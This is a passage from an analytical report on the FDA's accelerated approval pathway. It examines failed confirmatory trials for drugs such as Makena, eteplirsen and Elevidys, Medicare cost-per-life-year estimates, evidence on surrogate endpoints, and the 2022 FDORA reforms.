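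### Recruitment after approval

Before approval, joining a trial is often the only way to get a new drug. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that enrolment typically falls once patients can get the drug from a doctor. The companies they interviewed mostly welcomed the FDA's new power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, because it makes recruitment easier. The National Academies' workshop summary, *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023), explains that some patients do not have time to wait for full approval, but if a drug goes on sale too early, researchers may never learn whether it works, which harms later patients.

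A company can recruit in countries where the drug is not on sale, but the results may be harder to apply to American patients. This happened with Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. American doctors were already prescribing it, so the company recruited most of the women in its confirmatory trial abroad, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. When the trial failed, the company could argue that these women had been at lower risk than the Americans who used the drug.

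### Crossover

Investigators often let control patients switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse. This practice, called crossover, can greatly increase the number of deaths a trial needs to detect a survival benefit.

In the invented cancer from earlier, the drug raises median survival from 24 months to 32, and the trial needs about 508 deaths. Suppose enough control patients switch to the drug to raise their group's median to 27 months. The hazard ratio rises from 0.75 to about 0.84, and the trial now needs about 1,450 deaths. If the investigators planned for 508, they will probably miss a real benefit.

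Crossover doesn't affect outcomes measured before patients switch, such as progression-free survival or early quality of life, and it doesn't easily explain a trial in which treated patients die sooner. It is a good reason to be cautious about a negative survival result, but companies can also use it to excuse a drug that doesn't work.

### When a trial fails

Companies usually withdraw a drug when the FDA asks them to. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three companies that contested a withdrawal. The proceedings took 11 months for bevacizumab as a breast cancer treatment, 30 months for Makena, and seven months for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug. The Pepaxto case used the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022.

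The table lists the drugs discussed in the rest of this section.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory trial | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | 2008 | Failed by 2010 | Withdrawn in late 2011 |
| Makena, premature birth | 2011 | Failed in 2019 | Withdrawn in April 2023 |
| Obeticholic acid, a liver disease | 2016 | Failed in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2025 |
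| Eteplirsen, Duchenne | 2016 | Due in 2021, late | Still on sale |
| Golodirsen and casimersen, Duchenne | 2019 and 2021 | Failed in 2025 | Still on sale |
| Elevidys, Duchenne | 2023 | Failed in 2023 | Regular approval in 2024 for some patients |

### Bevacizumab

The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for metastatic breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth in a trial, though it did not extend survival. Kaltenboeck and colleagues say that four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. They attribute the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment, a kind of harm that progression-free survival can easily miss.

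In late 2010 the FDA announced it would withdraw the approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and the agency held public hearings before completing the withdrawal a year later. Interviewees in a study by Kaltenboeck and colleagues often gave this as an example of the pathway working as intended.

That seems fair, but the circumstances were favourable. The four trials reported within three years of approval, so most of them had almost certainly started before it. That meant Genentech didn't have to recruit patients who could already get the drug. It also had less to lose than a company with only one product, because it could keep selling bevacizumab for colorectal and other cancers.

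### Makena

The FDA's reviewers had doubts about Makena from the start. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) describes three rounds of review in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). In the early stages, reviewers questioned the only trial and the surrogate, which was fewer births before a set week of pregnancy. The FDA recommended more trials, and the company filed a formal dispute and lost. In the next round, several reviewers still opposed approval because they doubted that a confirmatory trial was feasible. The statistician eventually agreed to leave most of the remaining concerns for that trial to resolve.

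The trial took eight years to report. It found no benefit for babies and failed to reproduce the reduction in premature births on which the FDA had approved the drug. An advisory committee then voted only nine to seven to recommend withdrawal.

The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company refused to withdraw the drug, arguing that women had no alternative and that researchers should study it further. It asked for a hearing, which the FDA did not hold for two years. By then opinion had shifted, and a second committee voted 14 to one for withdrawal. The agency removed Makena and its generic versions in April 2023, 12 years after approving it.

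The close first vote suggests that the evidence left some room for disagreement in 2019. But the company could sell the drug throughout the proceedings, and women continued to pay for it, so the company benefited from the dispute whether or not it won.

### Obeticholic acid

Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016 because it lowered blood levels of a liver enzyme. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the confirmatory evidence, presented in 2024, did not show that patients taking the drug were less likely to die or need a liver transplant. A comparison with untreated patients outside the trial did show a benefit.

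Neither result settled the question. Some patients in the placebo group had left to take the commercially available drug, which may have hidden a benefit. But the outside comparison was not randomised, so it could show a benefit even if the drug did nothing.

Some patients on the drug had also suffered serious liver injuries. An advisory committee voted that the evidence did not support regular approval. The FDA refused to convert the approval but let the company, Intercept, keep selling the drug while the agency considered more data. In 2025 the FDA identified further safety concerns and asked Intercept to withdraw the drug, which it did.

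Evidence of harm often arrives before evidence of benefit, as it did here. In a trial, an independent board watches for harm and can recommend stopping the trial early. Patients who take the same drug outside the trial don't have that protection.

### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects the cells from the strain of contracting. The boys lose the ability to walk in childhood or adolescence, and most die of heart or respiratory failure as teenagers or young adults. Eteplirsen, a drug suited to about 13 per cent of patients, makes muscle cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can produce a shortened but partly functional protein.

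In Sarepta's first trial, eight boys received eteplirsen and four received a placebo (Unger, 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). After 24 weeks, investigators switched those four to the drug, so for most of the next four years the trial had no control group. At week 180, the boys' dystrophin levels averaged 0.93 per cent of normal. Only three of the 11 boys tested had usable muscle samples from before treatment, so it was unclear how much of the dystrophin the drug had produced.

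With its deadline approaching, the FDA asked for early results from another trial. Among 12 boys with usable samples, dystrophin rose over 48 weeks by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 per cent of the normal level, depending on how the analysts treated very low readings. The increase was statistically significant, but it exceeded 1 per cent of the normal level in only one boy.

Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the decision, agreed with Woodcock that dystrophin was a suitable surrogate and that eteplirsen increased it. They disagreed about whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to help patients. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, typically have a shortened dystrophin at 10 to 50 per cent of the normal dystrophin level. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that key FDA staff thought a level of about 10 per cent would be reasonably likely to predict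 a benefit.

Woodcock called for "the greatest flexibility possible" because the disease was rare and fatal and had no adequate treatment. Many specialists agreed. In a letter published by UCLA (2016), Duchenne doctors and scientists argued that any amount of dystrophin was reasonably likely to help, and that treated boys had done better than similar untreated boys.

By HHS OIG's count, the advisory committee voted eight to six against eteplirsen. Three of the six members in favour were consumer or patient representatives. The review team unanimously opposed approval, and Unger formally appealed Woodcock's decision to approve the drug.

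The 10 per cent figure came from comparing people born with different amounts of dystrophin. That is weaker evidence than a trial in which a drug raised dystrophin and patients improved, so the figure was not a proven threshold. But this uncertainty doesn't help Sarepta's case much, because the measured increase was about a thirtieth of that figure and nobody had shown that an increase of that size changed the course of the disease. Unger had the better argument on the surrogate, even if families had good reasons to want the drug.

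The appeal did not resolve the scientific question. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) reported that a review board had found the process adequate. The board encouraged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

The study the agency required afterwards may not settle the question either. According to BioPharma Dive, it tests only whether higher doses work better than the approved one. This design avoids the difficulty of recruiting boys for a placebo group. But if the doses produce the same results, doctors won't know whether all of them help or none do.

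### The sister drugs

Unger and others at the FDA had worried that approving eteplirsen would lower the standard for later drugs, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. HHS OIG's review suggests they were right. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs based on the same surrogate and similar effects, citing eteplirsen. One reviewer did not think the evidence clearly met the "reasonably likely" standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

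Two of the three were Sarepta's golodirsen (Vyondys 53) and casimersen (Amondys 45). The FDA rejected golodirsen at first. Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Unger was also concerned about infections and kidney damage. Peter Stein, another senior official, granted Sarepta's appeal but criticised the company for not running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time.

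Sarepta tested both drugs against a placebo in a single trial, ESSENCE, which took nine years. The trial had 225 patients aged six to 13, and its main endpoint was how fast they could climb four steps after 96 weeks. Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) announced in November 2025 that treated patients were faster than those on placebo by 0.05 steps per second, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.309).

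The company blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, during which patients missed doses and spent much of their time indoors. When it excluded the 57 patients whose treatment had overlapped with the pandemic, the difference increased to 0.11 steps per second. The company called this clinically meaningful, but it still wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Judging from the results with and without them, the excluded patients apparently did slightly worse on the drugs than on placebo. Missed doses could eliminate a benefit but wouldn't make it negative, so chance probably explains part of the increase.

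After nine years, we still can't tell whether the drugs have a worthwhile benefit or none. The p-value in ESSENCE implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.15 steps per second, which includes both zero and the effect that Sarepta considers meaningful.

According to BioPharma Dive, Sarepta's then chief executive, Doug Ingram, told analysts that the FDA had set lenient terms when it approved golodirsen and would seek withdrawal only if "no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit". If that's accurate, the drug is very hard to withdraw, since a company that tries enough analyses will usually find a favourable one.

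The FDA has not asked Sarepta to withdraw either drug. In March 2026, Sarepta said the FDA had told the company it could apply for regular approval, according to *Sarepta Announces Plans to Submit sNDAs for AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026) by PPMD, a Duchenne patient group. PPMD's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026) reports that the FDA accepted the applications for review in June and aims to decide by 28 February 2027. The applications include data from ESSENCE and from patients who took the drugs outside trials. PPMD welcomed the FDA's "regulatory adaptability".

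The failed trial has had little effect on sales. Sarepta's three exon-skipping drugs, which include eteplirsen, earned $238.5 million in the quarter before the announcement. They earned $230.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Sarepta Therapeutics (2026).

### Elevidys

Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, is a single treatment that costs $3.2 million and gives muscle cells the instructions for a shortened dystrophin. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young boys who could still walk. That October, its confirmatory trial missed its main endpoint. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

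Treated boys did better on some other measures, including how quickly they could stand up from the floor. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the trial was not designed to draw conclusions from these measures, but patient advocates and carers considered the improvements meaningful. In June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys regular approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

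Several patients later died of acute liver failure. In June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying the treatment to American patients who could not walk. That summer the FDA, under new leadership, skipped its normal withdrawal procedure and demanded that the company halt all shipments. Families protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. By August 2026 the label covered only those patients.

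The FDA was too lenient with Elevidys and then too abrupt. It granted regular approval after a failed trial, and that approval ended the company's duty to confirm the benefit in boys who can walk. After the deaths, the size of that benefit mattered much more, but doctors had little good evidence of it to weigh against the risk.

### Should patients keep access to an unproven drug?

Patients are willing to accept uncertainty when a disease is fatal, and they may also value improvements that a trial's main endpoint misses. At the National Academies' workshop, Barbara Bierer of Harvard Medical School pointed out that the FDA decides for a whole population, while each patient decides as an individual and may feel that a drug is helping.

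FDA officials have defended flexibility too. Stein told the workshop that "we must be comfortable with a failure rate", because accelerated approval means accepting some uncertainty. Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed also accepted keeping a drug on sale when its trial results were ambiguous. They feared the alternative might be a law letting companies sell drugs tested only for safety. Insurers might then refuse to pay, and companies would have little reason to find out whether their drugs worked.

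Individual experience is weaker evidence that a drug works than it appears. A boy with Duchenne may decline slowly on eteplirsen, but his parents can't know how quickly he would have declined without it, which is why trials use control groups. Patients may respond differently to a drug, but without a trial neither they nor their doctors can easily tell whom it helps.

The case for continued access is strongest for golodirsen and casimersen, because the disease they treat is fatal, ESSENCE did not rule out a useful benefit, and 88 per cent of the side effects reported in the trial were mild. The case was weaker for Makena, which did not affect even its surrogate in the confirmatory trial, and weaker still for obeticholic acid once doctors knew about the liver injuries.

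Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay of the FDA told the workshop that patients can sometimes keep receiving a withdrawn drug through expanded access, a scheme for treating people with unapproved medicines. This could help patients who have already started the drug, but the company must be willing to supply it.

Even when it is justified to keep selling a drug, patients need someone to keep testing it. If the FDA converts golodirsen and casimersen to regular approval on the existing evidence, Sarepta will no longer be required to find out whether the drugs work.

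### Were there warning signs at approval?

After the aducanumab controversy, the HHS Office of Inspector General examined whether other accelerated approvals had similar problems. It studied the FDA's files on 24 of the 278 drugs the agency had approved through the pathway by the end of 2021. It chose 10 because people it interviewed had raised concerns, and picked the other 14 at random.

The reviewers found serious concerns about three of the 24 approvals: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. Because of how they chose the sample, we can't conclude that one in eight of all accelerated approvals has serious problems. The other 21 had no comparable disputes, which is fairly reassuring about the FDA's usual process. But the reviewers did not judge whether the agency's decisions were correct or whether the surrogates were valid.

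For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA relied on analyses outside the companies' original plans. Sarepta first sought accelerated approval because it believed eteplirsen improved boys' mobility. The agency decided that this was not feasible and redirected the company to dystrophin, a secondary measure in the trial.

All three drugs had also met resistance from the FDA's own reviewers, its advisers, or both. Eteplirsen was the only one of the 24 to cause a formal internal dispute. Two of the three are now off the market, and eteplirsen's confirmatory trial is late. Three drugs are too few to show that internal disagreement predicts failure, but such disagreement would be a sensible reason for extra scrutiny.

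HHS OIG therefore recommended that the FDA specify when its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that Congress created in 2022, must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, but it accepted a recommendation to keep better records. HHS OIG had found no minutes or summary for 24 per cent of the 152 meetings mentioned in the files. In May 2026 HHS OIG closed both recommendations, listing the one on records as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented.

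## What has early access gained, and at what cost?

Accelerated approval has helped some patients live longer, but others took drugs that did nothing for them or made them worse. To judge the pathway, we have to add up these benefits and harms and compare the total with what the drugs cost.

### A simple sum

Suppose the FDA lets a company sell a drug T years before its confirmatory trial finishes, and N patients start taking it each year. With probability p the drug works, and patients gain b years of life on average. Otherwise they lose h years on average, because of side effects or because they gave up a better treatment. The expected gain is:

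life-years gained = N × T × (p × b − (1 − p) × h)

If each patient costs c more than they would have on the usual treatment, the extra spending is N × T × c.

In an invented example, 5,000 patients a year start a drug during three years of early access. The drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, patients gain 0.4 years of life (about five months), and if it doesn't, they lose 0.05 years (about 18 days). It costs an extra $100,000 per patient. The expected gain is 0.175 years per patient, or 2,625 life-years across all 15,000 patients. The extra spending is $1.5 billion, or about $571,000 per life-year. The table shows what happens if we double one input at a time.

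| Input doubled | Life-years gained | Spending per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,625 | $571,000 |
| Chance that the drug works | 6,000 | $250,000 |
| Benefit if it works | 5,625 | $267,000 |
| Harm if it doesn't | 2,250 | $667,000 |
| Patients per year, or years of early access | 5,250 | $571,000 |
| Extra spending per patient | 2,625 | $1,143,000 |

The size of a drug's benefit can make more difference than its chance of working, although the two look about equally important here. The chance can't exceed 100 per cent, while the benefit can be ten times larger for one drug than for another. If the drug added two years of life, it would gain 14,625 life-years at $103,000 each, even with only a 50 per cent chance of working. When the benefit is larger, early access can also extend life on balance with a lower chance that the drug works. That chance must exceed 33 per cent for a benefit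 of 0.1 years, but only 11 per cent for a benefit of 0.4 years.

The number of patients affects how much early access can gain or lose, but not whether it is worthwhile. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* reports that pertuzumab extends median survival by 1.31 years in one type of breast cancer, while erlotinib extends it by only 0.17 years in lung cancer. But many more North Americans could take erlotinib, so approving it a year sooner could gain about 26,000 life-years, compared with 12,000 for pertuzumab. These life-year figures assume that every eligible patient gets the drug.

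The years of access patients gain are hard to estimate because, without early approval, a confirmatory trial might have recruited patients faster, or a small company might have run out of money before finishing it. The FDA puts the median gain for cancer drugs at 3.1 years, according to Patterson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Merck credits the pathway with making pembrolizumab available about three years sooner.

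### Ninety cancer approvals in Medicare

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gains and spending for Medicare patients. The study started with the 97 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2012 to 2020, counting each indication separately, and excluded seven that lacked spending data.

Medicare publishes how many people use each drug but not which disease they have, so the researchers estimated the share with each disease from a large private insurer's claims. For example, 645 people in traditional Medicare received the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin in 2013. From the insurer's data, they estimated that 85 per cent of users were new and that half of those had the relevant indication. After adding patients in privately run Medicare plans, they estimated that there were 381 new patients.

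They then modelled how long these patients would live with the new drug and with the trials' control treatment. They took median survival from the trials and assumed a constant death rate. Under that assumption, a rise in the median from 12 months to 16 means an average gain of 4 ÷ 0.693, or about 5.8 months, for patients followed until they die. They used a second curve, based on progression-free survival, to estimate how long patients stayed on treatment and therefore how much Medicare spent. The model included patients who started a drug before its conversion, its withdrawal or the end of 2020, and followed them until the end of 2022.

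By this estimate, 178,708 patients gained 76,164 years of life, or about five months each. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $112,000 per patient and $263,371 per year of life gained (95 per cent confidence interval $180,139 to $373,884). The next table divides patients and spending by whether randomised trials had shown that the drug extended survival.

| Evidence on overall survival | Indications | Patients | Extra spending |
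|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit shown | 27 | 80,885 (45%) | $6.7 billion |
| No benefit shown | 30 | 86,085 (48%) | $11.9 billion |
| Unknown | 33 | 11,738 (7%) | $1.4 billion |

Early access would look better if judged by withdrawals rather than by survival benefit. *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and Wang, 2023) reports that 15 of 65 accelerated approvals for cancer between 2009 and 2022 ended in withdrawal. In the Medicare study, 17 per cent of patients took a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn, compared with 48 per cent who took one with no demonstrated survival benefit. But the share who took a drug for a later-withdrawn indication has been rising, and reached 26 per cent in 2020.

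### A few drugs supplied most of the gain

Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the life-years: nivolumab, an immunotherapy, for melanoma; pembrolizumab for the most common type of lung cancer; and pemetrexed with pembrolizumab and another drug for a subtype of the same cancer. The table shows how much the results differed between cancers. The average gains, and the spending per life-year for lung cancer and myeloma, are calculated from the study's totals.

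| Cancer | Patients | Life-years gained | Average gain per patient | Spending per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 19 months | $26,000 |
| Lung cancer | 30,501 | 22,286 | 9 months | $90,000 |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | 5 months | $380,000 |
| Breast cancer | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days | $4.5 million |

Patients with lymphoma lost life-years overall, at an extra cost of $2.8 billion. If we leave out melanoma and lung cancer, the remaining patients gained less than two months each, at about $900,000 per life-year.

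The FDA could have kept the few great successes and refused the rest only if it had been able to tell them apart when it approved them. If nobody could, the average across all the drugs is the right measure, just as an investor judges a portfolio by its total return. But the FDA did have some information. As the previous sections describe, its reviewers sometimes doubted a drug from the start, and drugs with a low benefit score at approval were more likely to fail.

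Of the six breast cancer indications, the three with a demonstrated survival benefit spent an average of only 16.3 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36.4 months for the other three. If patients had started all six drugs at the same rate, only 31 per cent would have received one with a demonstrated benefit. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, spending fell to $178,728 per life-year.

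### How far to trust the Medicare estimate

Some of the model's assumptions make early access look worse than it was. Many patients were still alive at the end of 2022, and the model leaves out the time they lived after that. It also leaves out some later spending, but treatment usually ends well before the patient dies. The model assigns no gain to drugs without survival data, though some of them probably help.

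Other assumptions make early access look better. The FDA had granted nivolumab three accelerated approvals for melanoma, and the insurer's data didn't always show which indication the drug was used for. The researchers attributed all this use to the indication with the largest survival gain, so the biggest item in the total depends on a favourable assumption. Assigning the use to the other indications raised the spending per life-year.

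The researchers also counted survival differences that were not statistically significant, and warn that this may exaggerate the benefit. I am less worried about that, because they counted losses as well as gains, and averaging the actual estimates is usually better than treating every uncertain one as zero.

The confidence interval for the total, 71,520 to 80,658 life-years, is narrower than the interval for melanoma alone, 28,425 to 42,497. If errors for the different cancers are independent, the total's interval must be at least as wide as the interval for any single cancer, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than published.

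### Was it worth the money?

American analysts often regard $100,000 to $150,000 as a reasonable price for a year of life in good health. Medicare paid well above this per year of life gained through early access, and patients spent many of those years seriously ill.

This result depends on drug prices as well as the FDA's decisions. If Medicare had spent 43 per cent less, the same gains would have cost $150,000 per life-year. Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare could pay less for a drug until the company shows a benefit. They also cite research finding that the prices of cancer drugs with accelerated approval do not rise when a confirmatory trial shows longer survival, so companies get little financial reward for proving that their drugs work.

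Kaltenboeck and colleagues estimate that drugs approved through the accelerated pathway account for between 2.5 and 16 per cent of overall prescription drug spending, depending on who is paying and where patients receive treatment.

### The estimate of 263,000 life-years

Defenders of accelerated approval often cite a 2024 estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained American patients about 263,000 life-years by 2022, a figure unrelated to the $263,000 above. Ágnes Benedict of the research consultancy Evidera and four co-authors published the estimate in the *Journal of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network*. Two of the authors worked for Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs approved through the pathway. The company's pharmaceutical division funded the work, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*.

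Patterson and colleagues, who work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed research group, used a similar method. They estimated how many patients started each drug between accelerated and regular approval, and compared those patients' survival with that of patients on standard care. The estimate covers 69 indications approved since 2006 and about 911,000 patients. The total gain ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years under different assumptions.

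| | Medicare study | Johnson & Johnson study |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals covered | 2012 to 2020 | 2006 to 2021 |
| Patients | 178,708, on Medicare | About 911,000, all ages |
| Life-years gained by 2022 | 76,164 | About 263,000 |
| Average gain per patient | 5.1 months | 3.5 months |
| Extra spending | $20.1 billion | Not estimated |

The average gain per patient is smaller in the industry study, so its larger total comes from counting five times as many patients. Just over half of Americans diagnosed with cancer are on Medicare, so doubling the Medicare figures gives a rough guess for the whole country of about 360,000 patients and 150,000 life-years, which is just inside the industry study's range. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the industry study's earlier start and how it counted patients.

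Naci and colleagues criticise the industry study for leaving out 47 per cent of eligible indications. This affects the total less than it may seem, because leaving out a drug has the same effect as giving it a gain of zero, as the Medicare study did for drugs without survival data. It does affect the average, because patients who took the omitted drugs are not counted. Naci and colleagues also object that the study took its patient numbers from a private database without giving details and used some survival results from non-randomised studies.

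A follow-up on blood cancers by members of the same team shows how much these choices can matter. Doherty, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in hematology*, estimated that 220,557 patients had gained 144,381 life-years by June 2024. They calculated patient numbers by scaling up a database of records from more than 450 oncologists to the whole country, which they think probably undercounts use.

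A quarter of the gain came from the 4 per cent of patients with Hodgkin lymphoma, who gained about four years each. The Medicare study, by contrast, found a net loss for lymphoma as a whole. Hodgkin lymphoma often affects young adults, who have many years to gain and are not usually on Medicare. But without a randomised comparison, it's hard to know how much of the four-year gain is due to the drug.

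Patterson and colleagues argue that critics who count drugs instead of patients underestimate the pathway, because doctors prescribe some drugs far more than others. The Medicare study partly supports this. Only 30 per cent of the indications had been shown to improve survival, but 45 per cent of patients received a drug for one of those indications.

A further study, *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, counted 233,305 breast cancer patients who gained earlier access to ten treatments. But it included only drugs whose accelerated approval the FDA later converted to regular approval, so it left out everyone who took bevacizumab for breast cancer. It can therefore estimate how much the successful drugs helped patients, but not whether the pathway as a whole helped them.

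Both broader studies found that early access to cancer drugs added years of life overall. I think they are probably right, though the total number of years could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Do surrogates encourage research on slow diseases?

Allowing shorter trials may also lead companies to develop drugs they would otherwise have ignored, an effect the calculation so far leaves out. This could matter more than getting existing drugs a few years sooner.

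The main evidence is the study by Budish and colleagues described earlier. It found fewer trials for cancers that patients survive for longer, except where the FDA accepts surrogates. These exceptions are mainly blood cancers, because doctors can often judge a leukaemia drug by counting cells in the blood and bone marrow.

The figure of 112 per cent more research on blood cancers, quoted earlier as private investment, also counts publicly funded trials. It compares cancers with the same five-year survival rate. The figure falls to 78 per cent after adjusting for the number of patients, and to 59 per cent after adjusting for the years of life lost to each cancer.

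Budish and colleagues found more trials for blood cancers than for other cancers only among cancers with better survival, where surrogates save the most time. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should also have more trials among the deadliest cancers, where a trial that counts deaths is short anyway. This is good evidence that surrogates led to more trials, though it can't rule out that the slower blood cancers happen to be the easier ones to treat.

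Survival followed a similar pattern. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that between 1973 and 2003 survival improved for both deadly and less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the improvement was mostly among the deadliest. Budish and colleagues used this difference to estimate what patients with solid tumours had lost:

- If solid tumours had followed the same pattern as blood cancers, their average five-year survival rate in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher.
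- In their data, going from a survival rate of zero to 100 per cent corresponds to 8.1 extra years of life, so 13.2 points corresponds to about 1.07 years per patient.
- Applied to each type of cancer, this gives about 890,000 life-years for Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone.

That is more than three times the industry study's estimate for 16 years of early access. But the larger figure has a 95 per cent interval of about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. It is also hypothetical, since solid tumours may not have a surrogate as good as the ones for leukaemia. Most of the benefit would require finding one, and accepting a weak surrogate would not have the same effect.

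Cancer prevention provides some further support. Of six drugs and vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer, four relied on surrogates and publicly funded trials supported the other two, so none of the six was privately developed without a surrogate. Companies tested cervical cancer vaccines, for example, by measuring infection with the virus that causes the disease.

A later study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, reports that its data contradict this pattern, because companies sponsor many trials in breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, where survival is fairly good. This evidence is weak because these cancers are common enough to offer a large market whatever the trial length, and because many breast cancer trials enrol patients whose disease has already spread.

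### Or do they encourage drugs that only move the marker?

Accepting a bad surrogate can also draw companies towards drugs that are less likely to help patients. Suppose a company can afford to test one of two drugs. The first has a 60 per cent chance of shrinking tumours but only a 10 per cent chance of extending life. The second has a 30 per cent chance of doing both. If the FDA requires longer survival, the company should choose the second drug. If the FDA accepts tumour shrinkage, the company will probably choose the first, and patients' chance of getting a drug that extends life falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

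*Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* notes that companies now fund most randomised cancer trials, so their commercial interests largely determine what the trials measure. It blames American and European regulators for accepting unvalidated surrogates. Even the Institute for Progress, which wants more use of good surrogates, calls aducanumab "a years-long detour for the field".

Blood cancers illustrate both the gains and the drawbacks. Research increased and survival improved, but investigators often don't measure survival directly. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12 per cent of randomised trials in blood cancers used overall survival as the main endpoint, compared with 35 per cent in solid tumours. In some slow-growing blood cancers, between 90 and 100 per cent of trials met their main endpoint. The drugs may be very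 good, but the endpoints may also be too easy to meet.

These arguments are compatible, because the extra research is valuable if improving the surrogate helps patients and wasteful if it doesn't. The leukaemia results are a good reason to fund the validation of surrogates in other slow diseases, but a weak reason to accept response rate in a cancer where it barely predicts survival. None of these studies estimates how much research weak surrogates have diverted, so we can't subtract that loss from the gain.

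### What the estimates leave out

Both life-year totals cover only cancer. They omit the HIV drugs, which may be the pathway's greatest success, as well as aducanumab and eteplirsen.

They also ignore quality of life. A drug that delays a painful relapse is worth something even if patients live no longer. Naci and colleagues think this omission is minor, citing research that found fewer than 5 per cent of cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2020 improved quality of life. But in the study of 46 accelerated approvals described earlier, 13 improved it, so the omission may matter more for these drugs.

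Side effects affect the totals only if they change survival in a trial, so a patient who spends six months feeling sick from a useless drug counts as having lost nothing. Medicare patients are older and often frailer than people in trials, so they may suffer more harm. The spending figures exclude tests, hospital care for side effects and what patients paid themselves.

Both models exclude patients who start treatment after conversion, which may be their largest omission. The FDA converted 51 of the 90 indications in the Medicare study, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival. If the drugs don't help patients in some of the other 26, doctors may still prescribe them for those uses for many years. A drug that works no better than an older one could therefore do more harm after its early-access period than during it.

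But some patients can't wait. In a cancer with a median survival of 12 months and a constant death rate, only about 12 per cent of patients would still be alive after the 3.1 years that the FDA says its pathway saves. The models include what these patients gain from the drug itself, but not the chance that a few extra months will let someone live until a better drug arrives, or the value patients place on having something to try. Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that* stresses the position of people with no other effective treatment. Yet in research cited by Naci and colleagues, many patients strongly wanted certainty that a cancer drug would help them live longer, and some would wait for the evidence.

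## Did the 2022 reforms restore the check?

In December 2022, after the dispute over aducanumab, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which gave the FDA stronger powers over confirmatory trials. The agency has become quicker to remove cancer drugs that fail, and it now expects most companies to be recruiting for a confirmatory trial before approval. But officials can choose whether to use most of the new powers, and they still make exceptions.

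### What Congress changed

The main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or within a set time afterwards. It must specify the conditions for the trial by the date of approval, and these can include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. If it decides no trial is necessary, it must publish its reasons.

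Companies must also report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. If a company has agreed to enrol 200 patients in the first year and has enrolled 20 after six months, the FDA should now find out while there is still time to add more hospitals to the trial.

The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. The FDA must give the company notice and an explanation, offer a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and consider a written appeal. It must also invite public comments and publish its response. The company can ask for an advisory committee only if none has already considered the withdrawal. None of these steps has a deadline, so the speed still depends on the officials in charge.

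Finally, Congress told the FDA to set up a council of senior officials to make its use of the pathway more consistent. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the council must meet at least three times a year and publish an annual report. The council advises the teams that review drugs, but they don't have to consult it.

The law did not stop the FDA from converting an accelerated approval to regular approval based on a second surrogate. The new powers over confirmatory trials also do not apply to the many cancer drugs that receive regular approval based on a surrogate.

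### When is a trial "under way"?

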